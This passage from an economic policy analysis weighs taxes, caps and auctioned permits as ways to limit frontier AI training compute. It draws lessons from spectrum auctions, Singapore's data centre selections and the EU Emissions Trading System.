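In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue for taxes on practical grounds. Governments already know how to assess, collect and audit them, companies already employ accountants, and the revenue could pay for AI oversight. Congress can also pass a tax by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use.

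A tax may have less of an advantage in Congress than it appears to. Senate rules exclude measures from reconciliation if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to another aim, which could rule out a tax meant mainly to restrain training. Permit auctions also raise revenue, and Congress authorised the first spectrum auctions through reconciliation in 1993.

Faivre and Cen acknowledge that companies may treat a tax as a fee and carry on, move to places with lower taxes, or lobby for exemptions. Lab A treats the tax as a fee when it pays $50 million a unit for 70 units, and the result is efficient if the tax matches the harm. But treating a tax as a fee is a serious problem when the harm is irreversible and nobody knows how large it could be.

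For catastrophic risk, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits, partly because companies would restructure to stay below any compute threshold. They recognise that such a tax does not charge more for more dangerous activity. It also would not slow training much. If the government takes 30% of Lab A's profit, the amount of compute that maximises its total profit also maximises the 70% it keeps.

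A tax on the text that models generate would also miss training. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends it over a tax on FLOP because a company that halved its compute per token would pay half as much FLOP tax while displacing just as much human work. That is a good reason if the aim is to pay for the effects on jobs, but a developer could spend heavily on training and owe nothing until customers used the model.

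A government could impose both a tax and a cap, but the tax might not reduce compute use any further. With a cap of 100 units and a tax of $20 million a unit, the permit price would fall from $50 million to $30 million and the labs would use as much compute as before. Only a tax above $50 million would make them use less, and the permits would then be worthless. If the government had given the permits away, the $20 million tax would still recover $2 billion of the $5 billion they were worth.

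## Would an auction pick the right developers?

A government that caps R&D compute could auction permits to use it instead of giving them away. No official would then have to judge which labs deserve permits, because they would go to the labs that expect to gain most and so bid the most. But those may not be the labs that ought to train, since a lab's bid doesn't reflect the harm its models might do to other people.

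### Running the sale

In a sealed-bid auction for a single training licence, each developer submits one secret bid and the highest wins. If the winner pays its own bid, every developer has a reason to bid less than the licence is worth to it, and a developer that misjudges its rivals' bids can lose to one that values the licence less. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. A developer's bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best bid is what the licence is worth to it. The price can look embarrassingly low, however. Brero (2025), in *Spectrum Auction Design*, describes a New Zealand spectrum sale in which a company that had bid NZ$7 million paid NZ$5,000.

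A clock auction suits the sale of many identical permits. In the earlier example of 100 units of R&D compute, Lab A values its next unit at $(120 − q) million and Lab B at $(80 − q) million. If the auctioneer announces a price of $30 million a unit, Lab A asks for 90 units and Lab B for 50. Their total of 140 exceeds the supply, so the auctioneer raises the price. At $50 million they ask for 70 and 30, and the sale ends with the same split that trade would produce. The labs could instead submit sealed bids listing how many units they would buy at each price, and the government would charge everyone the price at which demand equals supply.

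When all buyers pay the same price, however, a large buyer can gain by asking for less than it wants. If Lab B bids honestly, Lab A does best to ask for only about 47 units. The price stops near $27 million, Lab B gets 53 units and the government's revenue falls from $5 billion to $2.7 billion. A second-price rule for many units removes this incentive by charging each lab what its purchases cost the other bidders. Lab A would pay $1.25 billion for 70 units and Lab B $1.05 billion for 30. The smaller lab would therefore pay almost twice as much per unit, which would be hard to defend in public.

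If the government sells a few licences that differ, for instance in the size of training run they allow, it could use a simultaneous ascending auction. Developers bid on all the licences at once, in rounds, until nobody makes a new bid on any of them. A developer outbid on one licence can switch to another, so similar licences tend to sell for similar prices. The FCC adopted this format in 1994, with a rule that bidders who sit out early rounds lose the right to bid later, according to *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services* (Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues, 2011).

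The format is risky for a developer that needs several licences. In an example from Brero, one bidder values a pair of licences at 10 and has no use for just one, while a rival wants a single licence and values it at 8. When the price of each licence reaches 5, the first bidder gives up, but it may already be committed to buying one. Some auctions therefore end with a sealed round in which bidders can make offers for packages. The first bidder would win that round, because its offer of 10 for the pair would beat the rival's 8 for one.

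Bidders in any of these auctions can suffer the winner's curse, where they win because they overestimated the value of what was for sale. Suppose a licence will prove to be worth $200 million to whoever holds it, and five developers make independent estimates that are equally likely to fall anywhere from $100 million to $300 million. On average, the highest estimate is $267 million and the second-highest is $233 million. If all five bid their estimates in a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid and so overpays by $33 million on average. Experienced bidders bid less to allow for this, and an ascending auction helps them because they can see when others drop out.

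Misjudging danger has a similar effect. If developers would bear part of the cost of an accident, the one that most underestimates the risk will tend to bid the most. Experience helps less here because serious accidents are rare.

### When the highest bidder is the wrong one

Suppose a licence for a very large run is worth $10 billion to Lab A and $9 billion to Lab B. Lab A's run would impose expected harm of $6 billion on other people, and Lab B's only $1 billion. If the labs' own gains are the only benefits, Lab A's run has a net value of $4 billion and Lab B's $8 billion. An ordinary auction would still give the licence to Lab A, because Lab A would bid more.

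The government could correct this by charging the winner for its expected harm. Lab A would then bid up to $4 billion and Lab B up to $8 billion. Lab B would win and pay $4 billion for the licence and $1 billion for its expected harm.

The estimates do not have to be exact, because Lab B wins as long as the government finds that Lab A's expected harm exceeds Lab B's by more than $1 billion. But estimates of catastrophic risk can easily be off by more than that. Lab A's $6 billion in expected harm might represent a 1% chance of a $600 billion disaster. An assessor who thought the chance was 0.1% would charge Lab A only $600 million, and Lab A would win by $9.4 billion to $8 billion.

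Asking the labs how dangerous they are would not solve the problem. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) shows that payments can be designed so that the best bidder wins even when bidders care who else wins, provided each knows its own gains and losses. This generally fails when a bidder privately knows both its own gains and how its winning would affect others. If Lab A could be either safe or dangerous, and equally profitable either way, any statement that got the safe version a better deal would get the dangerous version the same deal, so both would make it. The charge therefore has to depend on something besides what the lab says, such as an outside audit or liability after an accident.

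In some cases nobody should get the licence. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) uses the example of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared other countries would get them, and both gave Ukraine large sums as it disarmed. In the paper's model, a seller whose goods would do enough harm earns the most by keeping them and collecting payments from those a sale would hurt.

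A regulator should at least be free not to sell the licence. If the two labs' expected harms were $12 billion and $10 billion, either run would do more harm than good. With accurate harm charges, neither lab would bid. A minimum price of $11 billion would also stop both, but it would exclude a harmless lab that valued the licence at $9 billion.

Resale can undo a good auction result. If Lab B wins and may sell the licence without any further charge for harm, Lab A can buy it for $9.5 billion and both labs gain. In a model of repeated resale described by Jehiel and Moldovanu, the same buyer ends up with the object no matter who owned it first, and that buyer may not be the best one for society. If permits are tradable, the government should therefore collect the charge for harm from whoever trains the model, at the time of training.

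### Paying to keep a rival out

A developer may also want a licence mainly to keep it from a competitor. Gilbert and Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist may patent an invention to keep a newcomer out of its market. *Auctions with Downstream Interaction among Buyers* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2000) lists their result among the early studies of auctions whose bidders later interact. Suppose a monopolist would earn $12 billion alone but only $5 billion beside a rival, and the rival would also earn $5 billion. The rival would pay up to $5 billion for a licence to enter, and the monopolist would pay up to $7 billion to keep the rival out, even if it never used the licence. The monopolist wins whenever its profit alone exceeds the two firms' combined profits under competition, which is usually the case because competition lowers prices.

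Cramton and colleagues extend the argument to an incumbent that can use the new licence itself and already holds M others. If each licence earns p₁ without competition and p₂ with one competitor, the incumbent will pay up to:

p₂ + (M + 1) × (p₁ − p₂)

A newcomer will pay only p₂. If p₁ is $4 billion and p₂ is $3 billion, the newcomer will pay up to $3 billion, an incumbent with one licence up to $5 billion, and an incumbent with three licences up to $7 billion. The more licences an incumbent already has, the more it will pay to protect their value. Newcomers who expect to lose may not bid, and the incumbent then gets the licence cheaply.

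A government that wants revenue may make this worse. In the first example, an exclusive right to the market is worth $12 billion, whereas two competing licences are worth $10 billion together. The exclusive right brings in more because its owner can charge customers more.

Frontier AI has several leading developers, which makes it harder to exclude a newcomer. If a newcomer would hurt two incumbents, each would prefer the other to pay to keep it out. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that one of the incumbents may stay away from the auction for this reason. When two licences are for sale, though, each incumbent can buy one.

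Selling permits in small units does not prevent exclusion either. In another of their examples, five firms compete for four permits, and none may buy more than two. Suppose a firm with two permits earns $8 billion if it has one competitor, and a firm with one permit earns $3 billion if it has two. A third firm will pay at most $3 billion to enter, while a firm that already has one permit gains $5 billion by buying a second and keeping the third firm out. Two firms therefore buy all four permits, at $3 billion per permit. Requiring at least three winning firms would prevent this.

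Letting firms trade permits may not help customers. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, points out that their result assumes nobody can transfer the patent. If transfers are allowed, the more efficient researcher wins the patent. But the two firms earn $12 billion as a monopoly and only $10 billion as competitors, so one sells its rights to the other and the monopoly survives. Tradable permits could likewise move research to more efficient developers without increasing competition, unless antitrust authorities block such deals.

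A discount for newcomers is one remedy. With a 25% discount, the newcomer in the first example can bid up to $6.7 billion and still pay only $5 billion. It loses to the monopolist's $7 billion bid but makes the monopolist pay more. With a 30% discount, it can bid up to $7.1 billion and win. The right discount depends on profits that the regulator doesn't know, and Cramton and colleagues warn that incumbents may claim discounts through front companies.

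### Bids that count safety

A regulator could require developers to pass a safety test before they bid. If it admitted only labs whose expected harm was below $3 billion, Lab B would win the licence in the earlier example. A test is relatively easy to administer, but it gives a developer no reason to be safer than the test requires. The auction would treat labs with expected harms of $0.1 billion and $2.9 billion alike.

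A scored auction takes account of such differences. The regulator could rank the bids by:

score = bid − assessed harm

Lab A scores 4 and Lab B scores 8, in billions of dollars. Under a second-price rule, Lab B pays $5 billion, just enough to match Lab A's score. It would pay the same total with a separate harm charge. Jehiel and Moldovanu discuss a general class of auctions that add fixed weights to the bids. In these auctions, honest bidding remains each bidder's best strategy if the payments follow a similar rule. The regulator would have to publish its assessments before it sees any bids. Otherwise, it could adjust them to favour a particular lab.

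Under this rule, a lab that cuts its assessed harm by $1 billion can win with a bid $1 billion lower. Like Christoph's risk-weighted permits, the rule rewards real safeguards, but it also rewards anything that lowers the assessed harm without making the model safer.

Bornstein and Bedi suggest refundable deposits, which do not require the government to estimate harm in advance. A developer that privately knows its model is dangerous should bid less, because it is more likely to lose its deposit. But the deposits would have to be very large to change who wins. If a disaster would cost $600 billion, Lab A's expected harm implies a 1% chance of disaster, and Lab B's implies about 0.17%. A $50 billion deposit lowers Lab A's top bid by only $500 million, to $9.5 billion, and Lab A still wins. Lab B would win only if the deposit exceeded $120 billion, even if tying up the money cost the labs nothing.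 A deposit also has little effect on the bid of a lab that wrongly believes its model is safe.

All of these fixes except deposits depend on officials or outside assessors judging the labs. Critics can fairly object that this turns the auction back into official selection, and for a single licence they are largely right. The labs' bids differ by $1 billion but their assessed harms differ by $5 billion, so the assessors in effect choose the winner.

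The objection is weaker for R&D compute sold in small units. In the example with 100 units, suppose assessors wrongly charge Lab A an extra $10 million for each unit. Lab A then buys 65 units instead of 70, and Lab B buys the other five. The mistake moves only a twentieth of the compute, whereas it could decide who gets a single licence. This is a good reason to auction units of compute instead of a few large licences.

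### Official selection in Singapore

In Singapore, officials choose who gets data centre capacity, a resource closely related to AI training. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and energy, and has since released capacity through competitions. The Economic Development Board (EDB), which runs the competitions with another government agency, opened the first in July 2022. EDB (2022) asked applicants to show how efficiently they would use energy, how they would strengthen the country's international connections and what else they would contribute to its economy.

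Before Singapore's data centre permit process opened, companies complained that they did not know how officials would compare the bids, Mingtiandi's *Singapore confirms data centre permit process will kick off next quarter* reports. The government had planned to approve at most three centres and 60 megawatts, but a year after opening the process, it awarded about 80 megawatts to four of more than 20 applicants, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot data centre* (2023).

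The second competition had stricter minimum standards. EDB's *Launch of second data centre* (2025) required at least half of a centre's power to come from approved green sources. It also limited the centre's total energy use to 1.25 times what the computing equipment uses, down from 1.3 in the first round. The agencies would assess everything else "holistically" and published no weights. In August 2026 they gave 50 megawatts each to four of more than 20 applicants, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026). The total of 200 megawatts is about a seventh of the country's existing capacity, which the digital ministry puts at more than 1.4 gigawatts (MDDI, 2026).

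The four winners of the competitions committed to exceed the minimum environmental standards, which they would not have done in a plain auction. Officials could also weigh benefits that are hard to price, such as research partnerships. A regulator of AI training could similarly ask developers to commit to testing models or sharing safety research.

But without published weights for the selection criteria, a losing applicant can't tell whether it needed greener power or more research spending, and outsiders can't easily check for favouritism. *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (Koh, 2026) reports that all four winners in 2026 already ran several data centres in Singapore, and that one of them, Equinix, had also won in the first round. This does not prove bias, since experienced operators may have had the best proposals. Incumbents also have an advantage in auctions.

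Speed is a bigger problem for AI. The first selection took a year and the second almost nine months, which is about how long better algorithms take to halve the compute needed for a given model. The next competition may be up to two years away. A regulator could run a clock auction for compute every quarter if it kept the safety assessments up to date between sales.

### After the winner has paid

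High payments might lead developers to cut safety spending or rush training to recover the cost. Economists usually reply that a payment already made should not change later decisions. If a careful plan would earn a lab $8 billion and a hasty one $7 billion, the careful plan still earns $1 billion more after the lab has paid $5 billion for its licence.

This reply assumes that the lab can pay its debts. Suppose a lab borrowed the $5 billion and has few other assets. A careful plan would earn $6 billion for certain, while a reckless one has an even chance of earning $10 billion or nothing. The careful plan earns more on average, but leaves the owners only $1 billion after they repay the loan. The reckless plan leaves them $2.5 billion on average, because they keep $5 billion if it succeeds and the lenders bear the loss if it fails. A lab in this position has a reason to gamble, and the winner's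 curse makes a winning lab more likely to be in this position.

Payments can also reduce safety work at a lab that has trouble raising money. Safety work used only about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week it measured, so a small cut to the lab's budget could remove much of that work. This risk is smaller for the largest developers, since the $3.5 billion that Lab A pays for 70 units would be 7% of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026.

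Letting winners pay in instalments makes this easier but attracts bidders who can't afford their bids. The FCC tried it with one set of licences, and the top three bidders went bankrupt, according to Cramton and colleagues. It would be safer to require payment in cash, limit how much of it a lab may borrow, and sell permits that last only a year. Refunds for unused permits would also help, because without them a lab whose permit is about to expire has a reason to start training before it is ready.

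The government can also protect safety spending by setting a spending requirement before the auction. If the rules require any winner of the single licence to spend $1 billion on safety, Lab A's top bid falls from $10 billion to $9 billion and Lab B's from $9 billion to $8 billion. In an auction with no charge for harm, Lab A then pays $8 billion for the licence and $1 billion for safety, the same total as before, so the government bears the cost of the safety work through lower revenue. If the government adds the requirement after the sale, Lab A has already paid $9 billion and must spend another $1 billion on safety.

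## What have spectrum auctions achieved?

New Zealand adopted auctions for radio licences in 1989, and the United States held its first in 1994. By the start of 2023 the FCC had completed more than 100 auctions and raised over $230 billion, according to *Spectrum Auctions*, a review by the consultancy CEPA. Small differences in the rules can greatly affect an auction's results.

### From hearings to bids

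Bazelon, Beider and Moore, in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study for the Congressional Budget Office, report that the FCC's licence hearings could take years and that critics thought the decisions often depended on trivial differences or political favour. Congress authorised lotteries in 1982, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences, many from speculators. Some winners made tens of millions of dollars, and phone companies had to buy the licences from them before building networks.

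Auctions assigned licences faster than hearings or lotteries. The FCC calculated that hearings took 720 days on average, lotteries 412 and auctions 233. The comparison is rough, since the FCC was judging its own programme and used the methods in different periods for different services. But auctions had an obvious advantage over lotteries, because few speculators will apply if they have to pay the market price. RCR Wireless' *GAO* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found auctions quicker, cheaper and more transparent.

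The FCC's first spectrum auction sold ten national paging licences for $617 million in five days, about ten times the early estimates. An auction of 99 mobile-phone licences had raised $7.7 billion by March 1995. Because the FCC sold them simultaneously, companies could assemble groups of licences that were worth more together than separately. Bazelon and colleagues conclude that the early auctions arguably gave licences to the companies that valued them most. The Treasury also received money that lottery winners would have kept.

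### Winners who could not pay

The FCC's worst failure was its 1996 auction of 493 licences known as the C block. The agency reserved them for small businesses and other favoured bidders, and let winners pay over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. The winners bid $10.2 billion after discounts, or $1.35 per megahertz (MHz) for each person covered. Larger companies had paid $0.51 for similar licences a year earlier.

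Most of the winners soon went bankrupt. Courts let some of them keep their licences while they disputed the debts, and the FCC did not settle with the largest, NextWave, until 2004. Nearly a sixth of the spectrum for American mobile phones went largely unused until then.

The payment rule explains much of this. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either $300 million or $100 million, with equal probability. A bidder that must pay in full at once will offer at most $200 million. A bidder that pays only 10% at first and can default on the rest can offer up to about $273 million, because it keeps the licence if the value is high and otherwise loses only its $27 million deposit. Generous credit therefore favours bidders who are willing to default.

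The licences may also have covered areas that were too small. CEPA cites an econometric study by Fox and Bajari, who argue that the FCC would have got a more efficient result by dividing the country into fewer, larger areas.

### Europe's 3G licences

European governments raised over $100 billion in 2000 and 2001 from licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks. They sold very similar frequencies, but the revenue per resident differed more than thirtyfold:

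| Country | Date | Bidders | Licences | Revenue per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | March–April 2000 | 13 | 5 | €650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 6 | 5 | €170 |
| Germany | July–August 2000 | 7 | 4 to 6 | €615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 6 | 5 | €240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 6 | 4 to 6 | €100 |
| Switzerland | November–December 2000 | 4 | 4 | €20 |
| Belgium | March 2001 | 3 | 4 | €45 |
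| Greece | July 2001 | 3 | 4 | €45 |
| Denmark | September 2001 | 5 | 4 | €95 |

Klemperer (2001), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, blames poor rules for most of the differences among the sales held in 2000. In an ascending auction, a strong company can always top a weaker one's bid, so weaker companies may not bother to enter. Britain had four mobile operators and offered five licences, with a limit of one per company, so at least one newcomer had to win. Nine newcomers entered the auction.

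The Netherlands copied the British format but had five operators for its five licences. Strong foreign companies joined the Dutch operators instead of bidding against them, so the only newcomer bidding was a weak one, Versatel. Versatel stopped bidding after one of the operators threatened to sue it for damages. The sale raised less than €3 billion, though the government had forecast almost €10 billion.

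Italy reserved the right to withdraw a licence if serious bidders did not outnumber licences. It got one more bidder than it had licences, and one bidder quit in less than two days. Switzerland let companies combine their bids at the last minute, and the number of bidders fell from nine to four in the week before the sale. There were four licences, so the bidders paid little more than the minimum price, which the government had set far too low.

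Denmark faced the same problem as the Netherlands, with four operators and four licences, but used sealed bids, so the operators could not see a newcomer's bid and top it. One newcomer entered and won, and revenue was almost double what most analysts had expected.

Klemperer was the main auction theorist advising the British government, so he had an interest in praising its design. Technology shares were also falling during these sales. But Klemperer (2002) points out that the Dutch sale took place between the successful British and German ones, and that officials and analysts were still predicting more than €400 per resident in Italy and Switzerland a few days before bidding began. Shares in the operator Swisscom also rose when the fifth Swiss bidder dropped out, by an amount that implied savings of about €570 per resident, with a margin of error of €320 either way. Even the low end of that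 range is many times what Switzerland received.

The weaker market explains the low prices in 2001, when analysts valued licences at about a tenth of the previous year's estimates. One company in Norway returned its licence to the government for nothing.

### Signals and shared spoils

Germany and Austria let bidders determine the number of winners. Each country offered 12 blocks of spectrum, and a company had to win two or three. Early in the German sale, MobilCom told a newspaper that its rival Debitel could use MobilCom's network if it failed to get a licence. This looked like an offer to make quitting less painful. Vodafone-Mannesmann ended several bids with the digit 6, apparently to suggest that six companies should take two blocks each. Deutsche Telekom first kept bidding for a third block, which drove up the price, and then settled for two. Germany got high revenue and six licence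 holders, but much of that was due to Deutsche Telekom's odd tactics.

The Austrian companies had learned from this. A week before the sale, Telekom Austria reportedly said it would be satisfied with two blocks if the other five bidders behaved similarly, but would bid for a third if any of them bid for three. Bidding ended soon after it started, at less than a sixth of the German price per resident.

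Companies have good reason to stop bidding early in such a sale, even without an illegal agreement. Suppose each block is worth €400 million to a company. If it buys two blocks at a minimum price of €50 million each, it gains €700 million. To win a third, it might have to push the price to €300 million before a rival gives up. It would then pay that price for all three blocks and gain only €300 million. Lab A had the same reason to hold back in the earlier clock auction.

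A higher minimum price would have reduced the damage in Austria. The government set the minimum at only an eighth of the price Germany had received three months before.

### Buying frequencies back

By the 2010s, most useful American frequencies already had users. Mobile carriers wanted some of those held by television stations, but they needed wide, continuous blocks, so any one station could demand an enormous price to move. Congress ended that power in 2012 by guaranteeing each station its coverage area but not its channel, so the FCC could assign new channels to stations that refused to sell.

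In the incentive auction of 2016–17, the FCC offered television stations steadily lower prices to give up their channels and sold the cleared spectrum to carriers. Carriers paid $19.8 billion for 70 MHz, and stations received $10.05 billion. A regulator could use a similar auction to buy back training permits if it had issued too many.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues simulated the FCC's purchase of channels from stations under different rules. The FCC had commissioned software to check whether the remaining stations could all broadcast without interfering with one another. With the best ready-made software, it might have paid stations over 20% more. It might also have paid 20–30% more if it had excluded stations on lower-quality VHF channels, because fewer sellers would have competed.

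The simulations also showed that the FCC made a costly mistake by first trying to clear a large number of channels and lowering its target whenever carriers bid too little. This raised payments to stations by 4–50% compared with starting at the final target. The range is wide partly because outsiders can only estimate what each station was worth to its owner. Some of the researchers helped design the auction, so their criticism of it is more credible than their praise.

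### An $81 billion sale

The largest American sale ended in early 2021, when bids for part of the C-band, a range of frequencies used by satellite operators, reached $81 billion. The total was so high mainly because the FCC sold 280 MHz, more than four times as much spectrum as in the 1995 sale. For a population of about 330 million, the price was roughly 88 cents per MHz per person, close to the 1995 price of 51 cents after adjusting for inflation.

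Licence terms also affect the price. The FCC had raised about $4 billion in 2020 from 70 MHz in a nearby band, roughly a fifth as much per MHz. Buyers in that band had to share it with other users and transmit at lower power.

Auctions with minimum prices can raise large sums or leave most of the spectrum unsold. The FCC needed almost $15 billion from its next large sale to pay for moving federal agencies out of the band. Some analysts expected the sale to fail because carriers had just spent so much, but it raised about $22 billion, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *30 Years of Auctions* (2024). In India, companies bought only about 15% of the spectrum on offer in a 2013 sale because the government had set minimum prices too high.

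### What consumers gained

Revenue is a poor measure of success, because the carriers lose whatever the government gains. Society benefits only to the extent that the money replaces taxes, which discourage work and investment. Hazlett and Muñoz (2009), in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*, value this benefit at 33 cents per dollar raised and compare it with what phone users gain from lower prices and more calls.

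Data from 28 countries between 1999 and 2003 show that calls cost less where carriers have more spectrum and where competition is stronger. In a simulation based on these data, the 140 MHz that Britain sold in 2000 lowers the price of a minute's call by 13% and gains consumers about $39 billion over time. The licences sold for about $34 billion, which avoided an estimated $11.3 billion in economic costs from raising the same revenue through taxes.

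The $39 billion estimate is based on the assumption that consumers benefited immediately, but few 3G networks opened anywhere before 2004. At the 5% annual discount rate Hazlett and Muñoz use, a four-year delay would reduce the figure to about $32 billion, which is still almost three times the tax benefit.

However, most of this gain came from releasing the spectrum, which a hearing or lottery could also have done. The auction's contribution was probably to release it sooner and to better operators. Hazlett and Muñoz estimate that another 60 MHz would save American consumers $8.8 billion a year. If an auction put it to use 487 days sooner than a hearing, the difference between the FCC's averages for the two methods, consumers would gain almost $12 billion, more than the roughly $9 billion the licences would sell for.

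Evidence that auctions select better operators is weaker. In a comment on a study of the British bidding, Klemperer argues that the bids are consistent with the most efficient companies having won, but this does not prove that they did.

Delay and idle spectrum can cost more than an auction raises. Hazlett and Muñoz estimate that consumers lost $67 billion between 1997 and 2003 because the C block went unused. That is more than six times what the winning bidders had promised to pay.

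They also criticise the minimum prices in Belgium and Greece, which each left one licence unsold. Klemperer defends those prices because the market was weak and the existing operators still paid €45 per resident. Hazlett and Muñoz calculate that if a new operator had received the spare licence free, Belgian consumers would have gained $2.2 billion and Greek consumers $3 billion, while the revenue saved only around $140 million in tax costs in each country. A newcomer might not have wanted even a free licence, but the governments could have kept their minimum prices and shared the spare spectrum among the three operators, and consumers would have gained over $1 billion in each country.

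### Do licence fees raise prices or cut investment?

Carriers often say that expensive licences leave them less to invest and raise phone bills. Hazlett and Muñoz do not test this claim, because they assume that companies ignore a fee they have already paid.

Auction fees do not seem to have left large American carriers short of cash. Less than eight months after the $81 billion sale, they bid about $22 billion in another auction. An official of CTIA, the carriers' trade association, told the Technology Policy Institute that they had invested more than $160 billion in upgrading their networks. But nobody knows how much they would have invested if the licences had been free.

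Weaker companies are more vulnerable. Some European bidders had trouble borrowing after the 3G sales, and most C-block winners never built the networks they had planned.

### A lapse and a return

Congress let the FCC's power to hold auctions expire in March 2023 and restored it in July 2025. The FCC held no spectrum auction that year. In June 2026 it sold 200 licences that had gone unused since bidders defaulted or withdrew in a 2014 sale. Seventeen companies qualified to bid, and the sale raised $3.57 billion, according to SatNews' *$3.57 Billion Milestone* (2026).

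The television company Dish had won many of these licences in 2014 and would have owed money if the licences had resold for too little. *FCC Raises $3.5 Billion in AWS-3 Wireless Auction* (Winslow, 2026) reports that Dish now owes nothing. This arrangement protected the Treasury but did not help phone users, since the frequencies had been idle for over a decade. The licences cover areas with more than 100 million people.

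The next sale, of another 160 MHz of the C-band, will start on 27 April 2027 (Telecompaper, *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*). Existing users have told the FCC that moving will cost them $4.33 billion (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*). Analysts expect the sale to bring the Treasury between $30 billion and $75 billion. R Street's *The Airwaves Are Going on Sale Again* argues that the FCC should care less about revenue than about getting as much spectrum as possible into use quickly. Winners will have to wait until December 2030 to start service in the 75 largest markets, and until July 2031 elsewhere (Forrester, 2026, *FCC*).

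### Permits that last for months

A developer could not wait three years to use a training permit. Even 233 days, the FCC's average wait, is almost as long as it takes for better algorithms to halve the compute a given model needs. A sale can be much quicker if the rules are already in place. In 2022 the FCC sold thousands of licences in about a month. But Portugal's 5G auction of 2021 took 200 days and 1,727 rounds, largely because the regulator let bidders raise prices by as little as 1% at a time.

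Radio frequencies also do not run out, as *The Invisible Infrastructure* (Westling, 2026) emphasises. A carrier can use the same frequency every day for years, and the FCC normally renews its licence without a new auction. A permit for 10^25 FLOP is used up once the developer has done that much training.

If permits lasted only a year, a developer that overpaid would lose one year's fee, whereas the 3G winners had committed themselves for many years to licences whose value then collapsed. If the wrong developer won, the regulator could correct the result at the next sale. But a legal dispute like NextWave's could outlast the permit, which is another reason to demand full payment in advance.

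Frequent sales would make it easier for developers to divide the permits among themselves. Klemperer observes that the most successful European spectrum auctions were the first of their kind, before companies had learned how to bid against each other. Five large developers bidding every quarter would learn quickly, and an equal split of compute is easy to recognise. This is a serious drawback of the quarterly clock auctions suggested earlier. Sealed bids, a substantial minimum price and a ban on joint bidding would help, but none would stop developers from bidding low in the hope that rivals did the same.

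The evidence on minimum prices in spectrum auctions does not transfer directly to training permits. Unsold spectrum is wasted, but an unsold permit means less training, which is the purpose of the cap. A permit regulator can therefore accept a greater risk of setting the minimum price too high than a telecoms ministry can.

The public still loses something when permits go unsold. Hazlett and Muñoz estimate that American consumers gained at least $150 billion a year from mobile phones by 2009, while all the FCC's licence sales up to March 2008 had raised $53 billion. If AI is similar, developers' bids will fall far short of what their models are worth to the public, so a low permit price would not mean that the public loses little from the cap.

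Radio licences are also easier to enforce than training permits would be. An illegal transmitter can be located with ordinary receivers, and the licence holder whose signal it disrupts has a strong reason to complain. An illegal training run doesn't disrupt anyone else's training, and rivals may not know it is happening. Developers would pay little for permits if they thought they could train without them undetected.

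## What has emissions trading achieved?

Like training permits, emissions permits are scarce only by law, which makes them a closer comparison than radio licences. The European Union's Emissions Trading System began in 2005 and covers power stations, heavy industry, and some flights and shipping. Each year a company must hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Covered emissions have halved since 2005, according to Dwyer's *Q&A* (2026), a guide to the EU's current review of the scheme. The cap caused only part of that fall.

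### What the cap caused

Emissions would have fallen somewhat without emissions trading. Factories produced less after the 2008 financial crisis, governments subsidised wind and solar power, and cheap gas sometimes displaced coal. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits* reports the European Commission's claim that total EU emissions fell 39% between 1990 and 2024 mainly because of the EU's trading scheme. That is hard to believe, since the scheme did not exist for the first 15 of those years and covers only about 40% of emissions.

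To isolate the effect of a cap, researchers compare covered firms with similar firms outside it:

effect of the cap = change at covered firms − change at similar uncovered firms

If covered firms cut emissions by 30% and similar uncovered firms cut them by 18%, researchers attribute the difference of 12 percentage points to the cap. They assume that both groups' emissions would have changed by the same percentage without it.

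*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for French manufacturers. The scheme reduced covered firms' emissions by 14% in 2005–07 and 16% in 2008–12, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. Firms cut emissions mostly by investing in cleaner equipment. The scheme accounted for only 28–47% of the total fall in industrial emissions. Similar studies found lower emissions in Norway but no clear reduction in Germany or Lithuania.

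Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, studied the whole scheme, including power stations, which emit far more than French factories do. They used each country's uncovered sectors to predict what the covered ones would have emitted without the scheme. From 2008 to 2016, covered sectors emitted 11.5% less than predicted, with a margin of error from 5.4% to 16.9%. Bayer and Aklin put the total saving at 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8% of all EU emissions. That is about 8% of covered emissions, since the scheme covered roughly half of the total. The 11.5% figure is probably higher because it averages across countries, so a small country can count as much as a large one.

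Power stations are not much like cars or home boilers, so emissions from uncovered sectors are an imperfect guide to what covered sectors would have emitted without trading. Subsidies for renewable electricity also affected power stations most. Bayer and Aklin got similar results when they controlled for renewable electricity, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

The broadest evidence comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024), which combined 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes. Introducing a carbon price cut emissions by 10.4% on average, or by 6.8% after correcting for the fact that striking results are more likely to be published. The estimate for the EU scheme is 7.3%. Nearly half the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but excluding them hardly changed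 the average.

The EU cap therefore probably cut covered emissions by 7% to 12% in its first decade or so. Its effect may well be larger now, because most of this evidence comes from years when permits were cheap.

### Too many permits

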